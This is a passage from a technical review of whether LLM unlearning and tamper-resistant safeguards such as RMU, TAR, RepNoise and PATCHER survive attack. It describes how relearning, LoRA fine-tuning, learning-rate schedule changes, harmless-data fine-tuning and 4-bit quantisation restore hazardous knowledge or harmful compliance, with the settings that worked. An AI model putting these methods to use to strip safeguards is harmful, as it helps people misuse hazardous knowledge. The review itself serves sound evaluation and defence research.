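During 50 steps of fine-tuning the edited network on background text that didn't contain the secret, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%. Recovering the secret this way would have shown that it was still in the weights, but the attack failed.

The results for Pythia-70M are closer to real use but less certain. Probe accuracy in the last layer was 92.9% before unlearning and between 85.7% and 92.9% after unlearning with four published methods. However, there were only seven memorised texts, and the 95th percentile of probe accuracy with shuffled labels is also 92.9% when the most accurate of five layers is used.

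A probe's result can also look like complete erasure when the information is still there. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M to remove the difference that their probe relied on. A new probe in the last layer then classified every text wrongly, scoring 0%. But a probe with no information should score about 50%, and reversing this probe's answers would give 100%. They recommend reporting whichever is higher, the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy. Testers should compare that figure with the score for shuffled labels instead of with 50%, because with seven texts a useless probe averages 65.6% after the correction.

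### How far the activations have moved

Researchers can compare the old and new models' activations on the same prompts instead of looking for a particular fact. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, then the direction with most of the remaining variation, and so on. Their "mean PCA distance" measures how far the activations have moved in the plane of the original model's top two directions, averaged over all the layers. They also used centred kernel alignment, a score between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when two sets of activations have nearly the same overall structure.

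The table gives these distances for the two catastrophic gradient-ascent runs from their four regimes, and for a third run at a lower learning rate. Relearning used the whole forget set, on which the original model scored 78.9%.

| Learning rate | PCA distance after unlearning | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 9.6 | 16.8% | 80.8% |
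| 0.000005 | 11.5 | 9.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | 133.2 | 0.05% | 2.1% |

Before any relearning, the distance was already more than ten times as large in the model that would not recover. That model's activations had also moved by about 121 on the retain set, so the large distance reflected severe general damage to the model rather than a precise removal.

Xu and colleagues say that such measurements predict recovery "under a fixed protocol", and their results show why the condition is necessary. Relearning on the retain set restored little of the lost accuracy of the first "seemingly irreversible" model, made with WAGLE, even though its PCA distance of 11.8 was almost the same as that of the model that recovered fully, at 11.5. A distance of about 12 is therefore little help in predicting recovery unless the relearning data are also the same.

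Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked at how sensitive a model's predictions are to its weights. For each weight, their measure CoFi takes the gradient of the loss on a text, squares it and averages over many texts. A high value means that a small change to the weight would noticeably alter the predictions. If $F$ is the list of these values, the structural change caused by an edit is

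$$\Delta\text{CoFi} = \frac{\lVert F(\theta_0)-F(\theta_u)\rVert}{\lVert F(\theta_0)\rVert}\times 100\%.$$

They calculated this separately for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep and for Wikipedia text. An edit using a method called DPO changed Llama-3.1-8B by 7.6% on the forget set, 17.8% on the related material and 0.2% on Wikipedia. A comparison with Wikipedia alone would have missed the damage to the related material and made the edit look well targeted.

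Ataee and Triantafillou ran the same relearning attack on 11 edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between structural change on the forget set and recovered accuracy. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the models in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the two quantities were unrelated, a correlation this strong would appear about 3% of the time with 11 models.

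The models that had changed more tended to recover more, the opposite of what Xu and colleagues' results might suggest. Recovery depended on what each edit had done. Three edits had changed almost nothing, so there was almost nothing to recover. Five had changed the model's response to the forget set but had little effect on Wikipedia text, and relearning restored 6 to 30 percentage points. The remaining three had damaged the model so badly that relearning restored at most about one point.

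Some of the correlation therefore arises because a model can't recover knowledge it never lost. Ataee and Triantafillou explicitly decline to treat a large change as proof of durable removal. The measurement on Wikipedia text is more useful in practice. It was 11% to 15% for the three badly damaged models and at most 2.2% for the five that recovered, so a tester can use it to spot when apparent resistance to relearning is really general damage.

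### Why relearning restores some directions first

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why so many edits are easy to undo. They used PCA to separate the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set into dominant directions, which account for most of the variation, and minor directions, which account for little. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along the dominant directions. A relearning attack then often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions, but a much smaller share along the minor ones.

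They argue that dominant directions represent features common to many texts, such as the subject or the grammar, so different training texts push the activations the same way. Minor directions represent details of particular texts, and the pushes from different texts tend to cancel out. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, the share of the change that relearning reverses after $T$ steps is approximately

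$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the attack. Each step removes a fixed share of whatever change is left, and that share is larger where the variance is larger. The number of steps needed to reverse all but a fraction $\delta$ of the change is then

$$T_k \approx \frac{1}{c\,\sigma_k^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

If relearning reverses 90% of the change along one direction in 10 steps, it needs 1,000 steps to do the same along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

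The derivation assumes that training changes the model only slightly, so its activations respond almost linearly to changes in the weights. It also assumes that the attacker's texts share the forget set's dominant directions, and that the constant $c$ is the same for every direction. An attacker might break the last assumption by rescaling the weights so that the model's outputs stay the same but some weights train faster. The formula therefore describes one kind of attack and does not guarantee a minimum recovery time.

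Xiao and colleagues used the idea to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's attack, holding back 20% of the questions. Adding MCU to RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score after the attack only from 49.8% to 48.7%. The best results came from combining MCU with two other methods. One of these, CIR, already removes dominant directions from the weight updates. Without MCU, those two methods held the score after the attack to 29.7%, and adding MCU lowered it to 26.4%. The test had only about 29 biology questions, so that difference is about one question.

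A further experiment supports the explanation better. Instead of removing the 32 most dominant directions, Xiao and colleagues removed 32 middling or random ones. After the attack, the score on the cybersecurity questions was 31.6% with the dominant directions removed, 36.9% with the middling ones removed and 37.6% with the random ones removed. The choice of directions therefore seems to matter, though the effect is modest.

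These results need not conflict with those of Xu and colleagues. Their least recoverable model had moved furthest along its top two directions, but it had changed far too much for the formula's assumption of small changes to hold. The PCA distance measures movement along only the top two directions, so it would barely detect an edit confined to minor ones, which is the kind that Xiao and colleagues expect to last longest.

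### When to use a probe

Probing a model before attacking it makes sense because the probe can make the attack unnecessary. If a probe recovers the fact from the edited model but not from a matching model that never learned it, the developer can't claim to have removed the fact, and testers don't need to run a relearning attack to show this. If the edited model's response to unrelated text has changed a great deal, testers should check for general damage before concluding that the model resists relearning.

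The relearning attack is still necessary when a probe finds nothing, because a different decoder might succeed. Even a perfect decoder could not show whether the change is permanent, since Rosati and colleagues prove that a model with no information about the target can still learn it quickly.

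## Refusal training and safeguards built to survive tampering

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves its hazardous knowledge in place. Finding that knowledge in the model's activations therefore refutes a claim to have removed it, but not a claim that the refusals will last. A developer who makes the second claim is saying that the model will keep declining those requests even after somebody changes its weights. This is harder to support than a claim that the model has permanently lost the knowledge, because an attacker has very little to teach a model that still has it.

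### Lasting refusal and lasting ignorance

Suppose two models don't explain how to grow a dangerous virus, one because it has had refusal training and the other because it was never trained on any virology. To get an answer from the second model, an attacker must find the right papers and teach it many separate facts. The first model already has the facts, so the attacker only needs to change how it responds to requests, and one change may work for every subject. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful requests and their answers was enough to make a model produce harmful responses. Ten answers contain very little hazardous knowledge, so the model must have learned the rest earlier.

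Casper and colleagues, reviewing research on filtered training data, find, as O'Brien and colleagues did, that filtering can keep a model ignorant of a whole field of science but does not durably prevent a simple tendency such as toxicity. Filtering also fails for niche scientific topics, which suggests that its success depends on how much the model has to learn. A few papers may be enough to teach a narrow subject, just as a few examples are enough to teach compliance.

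A claim about refusals has to rest on the absolute amount of effort needed to make the model comply while it keeps its other abilities. Comparing its recovery time with that of a model that never had refusal training doesn't help. If the comparison model complies straight away, its recovery time is zero, and calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

### How TAR trains against an attacker

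Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to raise that cost with TAR, the method of training against simulated attacks. They used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to protect both refusals and the unlearning of hazardous knowledge. For biology, it works as follows:

1. The developer unlearns the subject with an ordinary method similar to RMU. This first edit doesn't have to resist fine-tuning.
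2. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
3. At intervals along those 64 steps, the developer measures how far the attack has succeeded.
4. The developer adjusts the original weights so that the attack would do worse and the model would keep its other abilities. This is the outer loop, which Tamirisa and colleagues repeated 750 times.

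With $a(\theta)$ for the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the outer loop minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first loss is low when the attack has failed. The second combines the ordinary loss on the retain set with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that set. Calculating the exact gradient of the first loss would require tracing the influence of every original weight through all the steps of the attack, which takes too much computation. TAR instead calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to each weight.

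When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make attacks fail by training the model to keep the attacker's loss high, it learned to make the loss shoot up during the first few simulated steps, after which the loss fell again. They had more success training for high entropy, a measure of how evenly the attacked copy spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. After enough of this training, the simulated attack failed throughout. In one test of the finished model, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, which means that the right token typically got a probability below 0.1%.

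The table compares TAR with RMU, which has no defence against fine-tuning. The third column is an average over 26 attacks, and the last column leaves out the MMLU subjects related to biology.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack | MMLU before attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

On this evidence, TAR protected the unlearning far better than RMU did, but it lowered the general knowledge score by more than 12 points. Reducing the weight on resistance, $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$, from 4 to 1 kept the MMLU score at 62.5% but raised the score after attack to 39.9%.

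For refusals, the outer loop trains the attacked copy to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. The benefit was much smaller than for knowledge. Averaged across five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR and 72.5% with the original refusal-trained model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. One would expect the smaller benefit if a disposition is easier to restore than knowledge, but the refusal version also had only 100 rounds of the outer loop.

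### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In an early version of their paper, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that TAR could withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the claim as resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In their ICLR 2025 abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues claim only "hundreds of steps". In the revised paper, they assume an attacker with a limited budget, for example 500 steps, and test with 500 steps by default.

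The main reason is a software fault. Training programs usually shuffle the data, and a number called a seed determines the order. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a widely used data-loading tool had replaced their seeds with its own default, so their test attacks used only data orders from the simulated attacks. After fixing this, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The attacker made little progress for about 500 steps in every run, but then the results varied with the order.

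They also found that one of their retain sets contained a significant amount of forget-set material. TAR had therefore been training the model to keep some of the biology knowledge it was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained new models.

The shorter claim is more credible, and 500 steps is about eight times the length of the simulated attacks. But the claim depends on the kind of attack as well as the number of steps. One two-stage attack brought the WMDP-Bio score back to 58.7% when the simulations included nothing like it. Adding a 64-step version to the simulations cut the score after the full attack to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses in TAR. It also suggests that TAR may give much less protection against an attack its developers did not think of.

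### How small changes to a test can overturn its result

Qi and colleagues tested whether TAR and RepNoise still worked after small changes to their developers' experiments. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of such questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues first reran the original attacks with different seeds. In the original RepNoise tests, shuffling was off, so every run presented the examples in the same order. They turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one after the same attack. They also repeated three 1,000-step attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these failed completely and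 the third achieved partial recovery, to about 45%. Those figures were within the range of the new runs. But the most successful of five runs, which is the one that matters for security, exceeded 60% for every attack, not far below the unprotected model's score.

When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training programs with a standard public one, the attacks generally succeeded more consistently. A modest change to how the learning rate varied during training was also enough to consistently restore most of the TAR model's biology score across runs.

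They then found that the TAR model's gradients were enormous during the first few steps of the original attacks, and the resulting updates probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. With the changed schedule, training was stable and the loss fell smoothly. TAR's resistance may therefore depend on the attacker's training going wrong at the start. This fits a limitation that Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge, which is that when an attack fails to restore the hazardous knowledge, the attacked model also does badly on everything else. They consider this the attacker's problem, which is reasonable for a safeguard, but an attack that fails this way is poor evidence of unlearning.

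Fine-tuning on harmless data gave stronger evidence that the knowledge was still there. Fine-tuning the TAR model on its biology retain set, the material it was supposed to keep, restored much of its WMDP-Bio score. 100 harmless examples were enough to make the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. Qi and colleagues conclude that researchers should be cautious about describing either method as removing information.

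Even before an attack, the score depended on how the model was tested. The first TAR model scored about 25% in the standard format, which uses only the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full replies, it scored more than 45%. The retrained TAR model did not have this weakness, but it often produced nonsense when asked ordinary questions such as "What is microbiology?"

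Qi and colleagues also measured side effects that the original evaluation had missed. GSM8K tests school mathematics, HumanEval tests programming, and the last column gives the share of a set of harmful requests that each model fulfilled.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TAR | 65.7% | 74.4% | 54.7% | 4.3% |
| First TAR model | 55.7% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 29.9% |
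| Retrained TAR model | 55.0% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 18.8% |

Both TAR models had almost lost the ability to do school mathematics, although the MMLU score alone makes the damage look moderate. They also fulfilled more harmful requests than the original Llama model. Tamirisa and colleagues had trained them to lose biology knowledge, and this training seems to have weakened Llama's existing refusals. A developer who tries to make the removal of knowledge resistant to tampering therefore needs to test the model's refusals separately.

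Finally, the developers' summary of their results obscured the most successful attacks. Of the 28 original attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, 20 fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and Tamirisa et al. and Qi et al. both found that these two bypassed the safeguard. As an invented example, if 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be about 28%. That looks like near-total success for the safeguard, even though anybody who used LoRA could get most of the knowledge back.

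Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which changes a safeguard should withstand, then test it with attacks designed to defeat it. They also recommend repeating each attack with different seeds and using several measures of both safety and utility. They compare this approach with the TL-15 rating for safes, which is useful to buyers because it certifies that a safe can resist a specific threat, an expert working for 15 minutes with a limited set of common burglary tools.

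They also have reason to be cautious based on past defences. For about a decade, researchers have published defences against inputs altered to fool neural networks, and other researchers have repeatedly broken those defences with slightly adapted attacks.

### TamperBench

Two case studies cannot show how common these failures are. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR. Eight of the attacks were forms of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal activations while it was running. For each pairing of a model and an attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, or 7,560 trials in all, and the paper reported the most harmful result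 for each pairing.

StrongREJECT scores harmfulness from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific, convincing answer to a harmful request. For every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74.

A result counted only if the attacked model kept at least 90% of its starting score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, so a model that started at 50% had to score at least 45% afterward. Without this limit, the search can select models that agree to everything but are too damaged to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. MMLU-Pro doesn't measure every ability, but it was a fairly good indicator of the others tested. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores on conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of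 cases.

The limit is relative to the model the attacker starts with, which makes the result for TAR harder to interpret. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against about 45% for the original. Some of the apparent safety may come from a weaker model writing less convincing answers. The size of the benefit also depends on the grader. With a second automatic grader, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for the TAR model and 0.76 for the undefended model, a much larger difference. TAR probably makes this model somewhat harder to misuse, but with a loss of capability that few developers would accept.

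A score above 0.74 does not always mean that an attack broke a safeguard. Some of the 21 were base models without safety training, and Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before any tampering. Comparing models with and without a defence is more informative, so Hossain and colleagues applied each of seven published defences to three models. On two of those models, four defences changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. None of the seven resisted the full set of attacks while preserving utility. Greater model size did not seem to help either, since Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 in a smaller experiment.

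These results are consistent with a gap that Hossain and colleagues cite from Casper and colleagues' review of the field. Developers of tamper-resistant safeguards often report that their methods resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When researchers who did not build the safeguards test the best available methods, they find that these resist only several hundred. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because developers tend to fix the attacks that break their method and publish once it survives the rest, whereas an outsider can choose an attack after seeing the finished defence.

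Step counts also leave out attacks that don't involve training, such as TamperBench's changes to internal activations. More broadly, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks work against defences of this kind.

### What a temporary safeguard is worth

Defenders can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance, but say that it increases the resources they need at first and can supplement other protections. Qi and colleagues agree that a defence against weaker threats can be useful in practice, for instance if it stops customers from accidentally destroying a model's refusals when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

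TamperBench has some evidence for this reply. Hossain and colleagues tried a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, which raised the harmfulness score of an undefended Qwen3-8B to 0.56. With Booster, a defence that trains the model to be less sensitive to harmful data, the score was 0.07 once they had tuned the defence's settings. On Llama-3-8B, Booster only lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model in this experiment scored at least 0.82. Booster could therefore be worth using where a little harmful text might slip into a customer's data, but it would not stop a determined attacker.

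Developers are still trying to extend this protection. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* introduces PATCHER, which trains against longer simulated attacks than earlier methods could afford. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights as $\delta$, and reuses that change for many defensive updates. Each update minimises

$$\alpha L(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)L(\theta),$$

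where $L$ is the loss on safe responses and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The model therefore learns to respond safely both with and without the attacker's change. This saves a great deal of computation, because TAR simulates a new attack for every outer update.

After full fine-tuning on one harmful dataset, harmful requests succeeded 56.0% of the time on a small Qwen model with ordinary safety training and 18.2% of the time on one defended with PATCHER, which is the 67.5% reduction in the paper's abstract. After fine-tuning on a different harmful dataset, the rates for the same requests were 76.1% and 71.4%. The improvement is real, but quoting only the first figure would leave out how much it depends on the attacker's data. In the first test, the requests succeeded 91.2% of the time on a model defended with TAR, which is worse than ordinary safety training. The team that developed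 PATCHER also ran the competing methods, so someone else should repeat this comparison too.

Another weakness of making safeguards harder to remove deliberately is that one person can remove them and share the resulting model with people who would never run a difficult attack themselves. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned and shared thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. A safeguard therefore deters casual misuse only until a version of the model without it becomes easy to find.

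The case for a temporary safeguard is stronger when the reversal would be accidental. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions has no reason to look for an unsafe copy, and it benefits if the refusals survive its own training. In TamperBench, the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after harmless fine-tuning was 0.26 with a defence named CRL and 0.35 without it. After malicious attacks, it was 0.85 in both cases.

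## The attacker a claim must describe

CRL helped against harmless fine-tuning but not against attacks, so whether a safeguard lasts depends on who changes the weights. A claim of irreversibility has to describe what access to the model the attacker has, what data they have, what they know about the defence, which operations they are allowed, what their goal is, and how much of the model's general ability they will sacrifice. If a developer leaves any of these out, an edit can seem permanent just because a weak attacker failed to reverse it.

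### Access to the model

To an attacker who can only send prompts, the gradient-ascent version of Yi-6B that withstood every prompt tried on it would look permanently changed. But fine-tuning that model on the forget set restored it.

A fine-tuning service gives an attacker more access than querying a fixed model but less than holding the weights. The customer supplies examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model that the customer can query but not download. In *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout*, Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's service to change facts in GPT-4o-mini. They chose the examples and the number of passes through them, but the service set the learning rate and batch size. The service accepted false birthdays for Roger Federer and Abraham Lincoln but rejected examples that changed Hillary Clinton's birthday or the address of the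 White House.

A claim of irreversibility is easier to defend if it covers only attackers who are customers of a fine-tuning service, because they can't try every learning rate or alter the weights directly. But the claim then depends on the provider's restrictions as well as on the edit, and Casper and colleagues cite several papers in which researchers tampered with models through such services.

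An attacker who has the full weights can use any training method and switch off any filter the developer supplied with the model. Researchers have tested tamper resistance mainly against fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues list other operations that can weaken a safeguard, including deleting weights, merging two models and storing the weights at lower precision.

### The attacker's data

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, changed one part of an attack at a time. They used a Llama model with 1 billion weights that had learned about TOFU's invented authors, and their forget set was a tenth of the TOFU data. They edited one copy of the model with RMU, one with NPO and one with their own method, FRP, then compared all three with a model retrained without the forget set. FRP sets 3% of the weights in part of each layer to zero, choosing those that matter more for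 the forget set than for the retain set.

Their measure, extraction strength, depends on how much of an answer somebody must supply before the model can finish it:

$$\text{ES} = 1-\frac{k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $k$ is the number of opening tokens the model must see before it can complete the rest. A model that needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.25. The table shows average scores on the forget set. Unless otherwise noted, each attack made one pass through the data with a version of Adam and a learning rate of 0.00001.

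| Attack | Retrained model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Retain set | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget set | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Paraphrased forget set | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Both sets | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
| Both sets, half the learning rate | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Both sets, ten passes | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

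A tester who fine-tuned the RMU model on the retain set alone would conclude that the edit had held. Adding the forgotten examples raised the score from 0.039 to 0.461, although they made up a tenth of the combined data. The retrained model reached just 0.068 after the same attack, so new learning explains little of the RMU model's recovery.

Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks are strong when they train on the forgotten examples and that indirect substitutes recover far less. Comparing the attack that used only the retain set with the one that used both sets supports this, because the two involved nearly the same amount of training. The comparison with paraphrases is much weaker evidence, because the forget set on its own recovered only slightly more than the paraphrases did. A single pass through a small set involves few updates, so these two attacks may have failed because they were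 short. To isolate the effect of the data, a tester would have to give every attack the same number of updates.

Two edits made with the same method can also respond differently to fine-tuning. Another RMU version of this model scored 0.291 after fine-tuning on the retain set, 0.420 on the forget set and 0.701 on both.

Part of the explanation is that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text makes use of it. If a weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies an input $x_j$, its gradient is

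$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = g_i\,x_j,$$

where $g_i$ measures how the loss responds to the result. If $x_j$ is zero throughout the retain set, fine-tuning on that set leaves the weight alone, and an edit to it survives. Text from the forget set can make $x_j$ active again, which removes this protection.

Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a score called FRAG, which is high when an edit changes weights that matter for the forget set and spares those that matter for the retain set. They were responding to Siddiqui and colleagues, who found that image classifiers were harder to restore when their weights had moved further. Distance alone can mislead, because random noise moved the weights of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model almost as far as FRP did, yet lowered the model's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Across 30 edited models, the rank correlation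 with the amount recovered was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. FRAG takes seconds or minutes to calculate, so it is useful for choosing between edits. It can't replace an attack, because it distinguishes targeted edits from diffuse ones much better than it ranks the diffuse ones.

### What the attacker wants

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, assumed the opposite about the attacker's data. They gave their attacker only the retain set, unrelated text or a mixture of the two, arguing that access to the forget set is unrealistic and would defeat the purpose of protecting privacy. This is sensible for private details such as a home address, but their forget set also contains copyrighted text and harmful content. Anyone who has bought a book has its text, and someone who wants harmful content from a model may be able to find examples. A claim therefore needs to describe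 a different attacker for each of these three kinds of material, even when a developer removes them together.

The attacker's goal also determines what counts as success. An average extraction strength of 0.12 could mean that the model needs a long hint for every answer, or that it gives 12% of the answers in full and none of the rest. The second would be a serious failure if the answers were people's addresses, so a privacy claim should include the worst case for any individual as well as the average.

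An attacker's goal also affects how much damage to the model they will tolerate. Someone who wants help with a long biology project needs a model that still reasons well, which is why TamperBench excluded attacks that reduced a model's general ability too much. But an attacker who wants only one telephone number can accept a model that has become useless for everything else, so a utility limit suited to the biology project would wrongly exclude an attack that successfully extracted the number.

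### Choosing settings that work

In Chen and colleagues' attack on both sets, halving the learning rate made the RMU edit look almost permanent. Raising the rate to 0.0001, ten times the usual rate, also hid most of the recovery. The score reached only 0.134, and the model's utility fell from 0.581 to 0.445. A tester who tried only these two rates would have missed the recovery to 0.461 at a rate between them.

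The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, mattered even more. At a learning rate of 0.0001, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model. It barely changed the retrained model either, which suggests the updates were too small to count as an attack. Another optimiser, Adagrad, raised the RMU model's score to 0.597 at the same learning rate. Plain gradient descent can still work as an attack in other settings, since Rosati and colleagues used it to raise biology scores in their rescaling experiments.

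Chen and colleagues count only attacks that raise at least one edited model's score by 0.10 or more. This is a good precaution, because an attack that fails against every edited model can't show that one edit is stronger than another. FRP had the lowest final score of the three edits in all eight attacks that met this threshold, although it had also started with a lower score than NPO.

FRP resisted the attack better, but the edit left the model with a utility of 0.405, against 0.593 for the retrained model. To check whether this damage explained the resistance, Chen and colleagues compared RMU and FRP models with similar utility, and the attack still recovered 1.9 to 4.9 times less from FRP. But ten passes raised FRP's score to 0.752, about twice that of the retrained model. An attacker who kept going recovered most of the knowledge whichever method was used, so the FRP result supports a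 claim that the edit delays recovery.

### Lower precision

Saving an edited model in bf16 can erase very small changes to its weights. People who want to run a model on cheaper hardware often round much more coarsely, a process called quantisation. Storing each weight in 4 bits leaves at most 16 possible values. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, give a common rule for the gap between neighbouring values:

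$$\Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1}-1}$$

Here $N$ is the number of bits and the maximum is over a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 0.7, the gap is 0.1 with 4 bits and about 0.0055 with 8. Suppose an edit changes a weight from 0.23 to 0.24. With 4 bits, both round to 0.2 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, they round to different values and most of the edit survives.

*QUAIL* (2026) points out that if this happens to enough weights, the compressed edited model is practically the same as the compressed original. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities are especially vulnerable because they tend to spread tiny changes across all the weights.

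*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) drew attention to the problem by testing unlearned models on news articles. On average, the models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge at full precision and about 54% after their weights were rounded to 4 bits. One model edited with NPO scored zero on questions about both the forgotten and the retained articles. After rounding, it scored 25.4 out of 100 on the forgotten articles and 27.9 on the retained ones.

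Rounding the weights uses no new data, so any knowledge recovered from the compressed model must already have been in the edited weights. That makes such recovery clearer evidence of suppression than recovery after fine-tuning on related text. A retrained model is still a useful comparison, because a broken model that becomes fluent again can also get some answers right by chance.

Another explanation, from Wang and colleagues, is that unlearning often succeeds only in a narrow region around the edited weights, so a small change in some other direction can undo it. They simulated rounding during unlearning to widen this region. For one model edited with gradient ascent, this lowered the score on forgotten articles after 4-bit rounding from 50.1 to 28.3, but it also lowered the score on retained articles from 47.7 to 32.8.

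Not every edit fails this way. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its method kept memorisation low after 4-bit rounding. The rounding test takes little compute and doesn't require the forgotten data, so there is little reason to omit it when people are likely to compress the model. Passing it doesn't show that an edit will survive fine-tuning.

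### Supplying the missing knowledge

An attacker may not need to restore the knowledge if the model can get it from the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers in the WMDP-Bio forget set and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The "closed-book" version of the test gave a model only the question, and the "open-book" version added the abstract.

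The filtered models did well on the open-book version because they could use the biology in the abstracts even though they had not learned it in training. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstracts, so the two safeguards protected against different things. But no defence withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstracts.

This limits what filtering can protect against, but it doesn't contradict the evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. A model can lack some biology knowledge and still help somebody use biology papers.

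O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the extra danger may be small if the attacker could read the same papers directly. Their questions also required little more than finding an answer in a short passage. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for information in their own field better than non-experts do, and that nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of large models. A model that lacks knowledge of a field might therefore be a poor research assistant even with a search engine, but the open-book test can't show whether it would be.

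When a provider runs a model on its own computers, the model's ability to read supplied material can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology and withhold it from everyone else. But people who download a model can connect it to any source they like.

### Customers with no wish to attack

A business that fine-tunes a model on its own documents usually has none of the forgotten data and isn't trying to recover it. Chen and colleagues' attack with the retain set is close to this case. In one test, RMU had lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity part of WMDP from 44.6% to 27.0%, and one pass of fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to 42.4%. The MMLU score stayed at about 57%, so a customer who checked only general performance would not have noticed the change.

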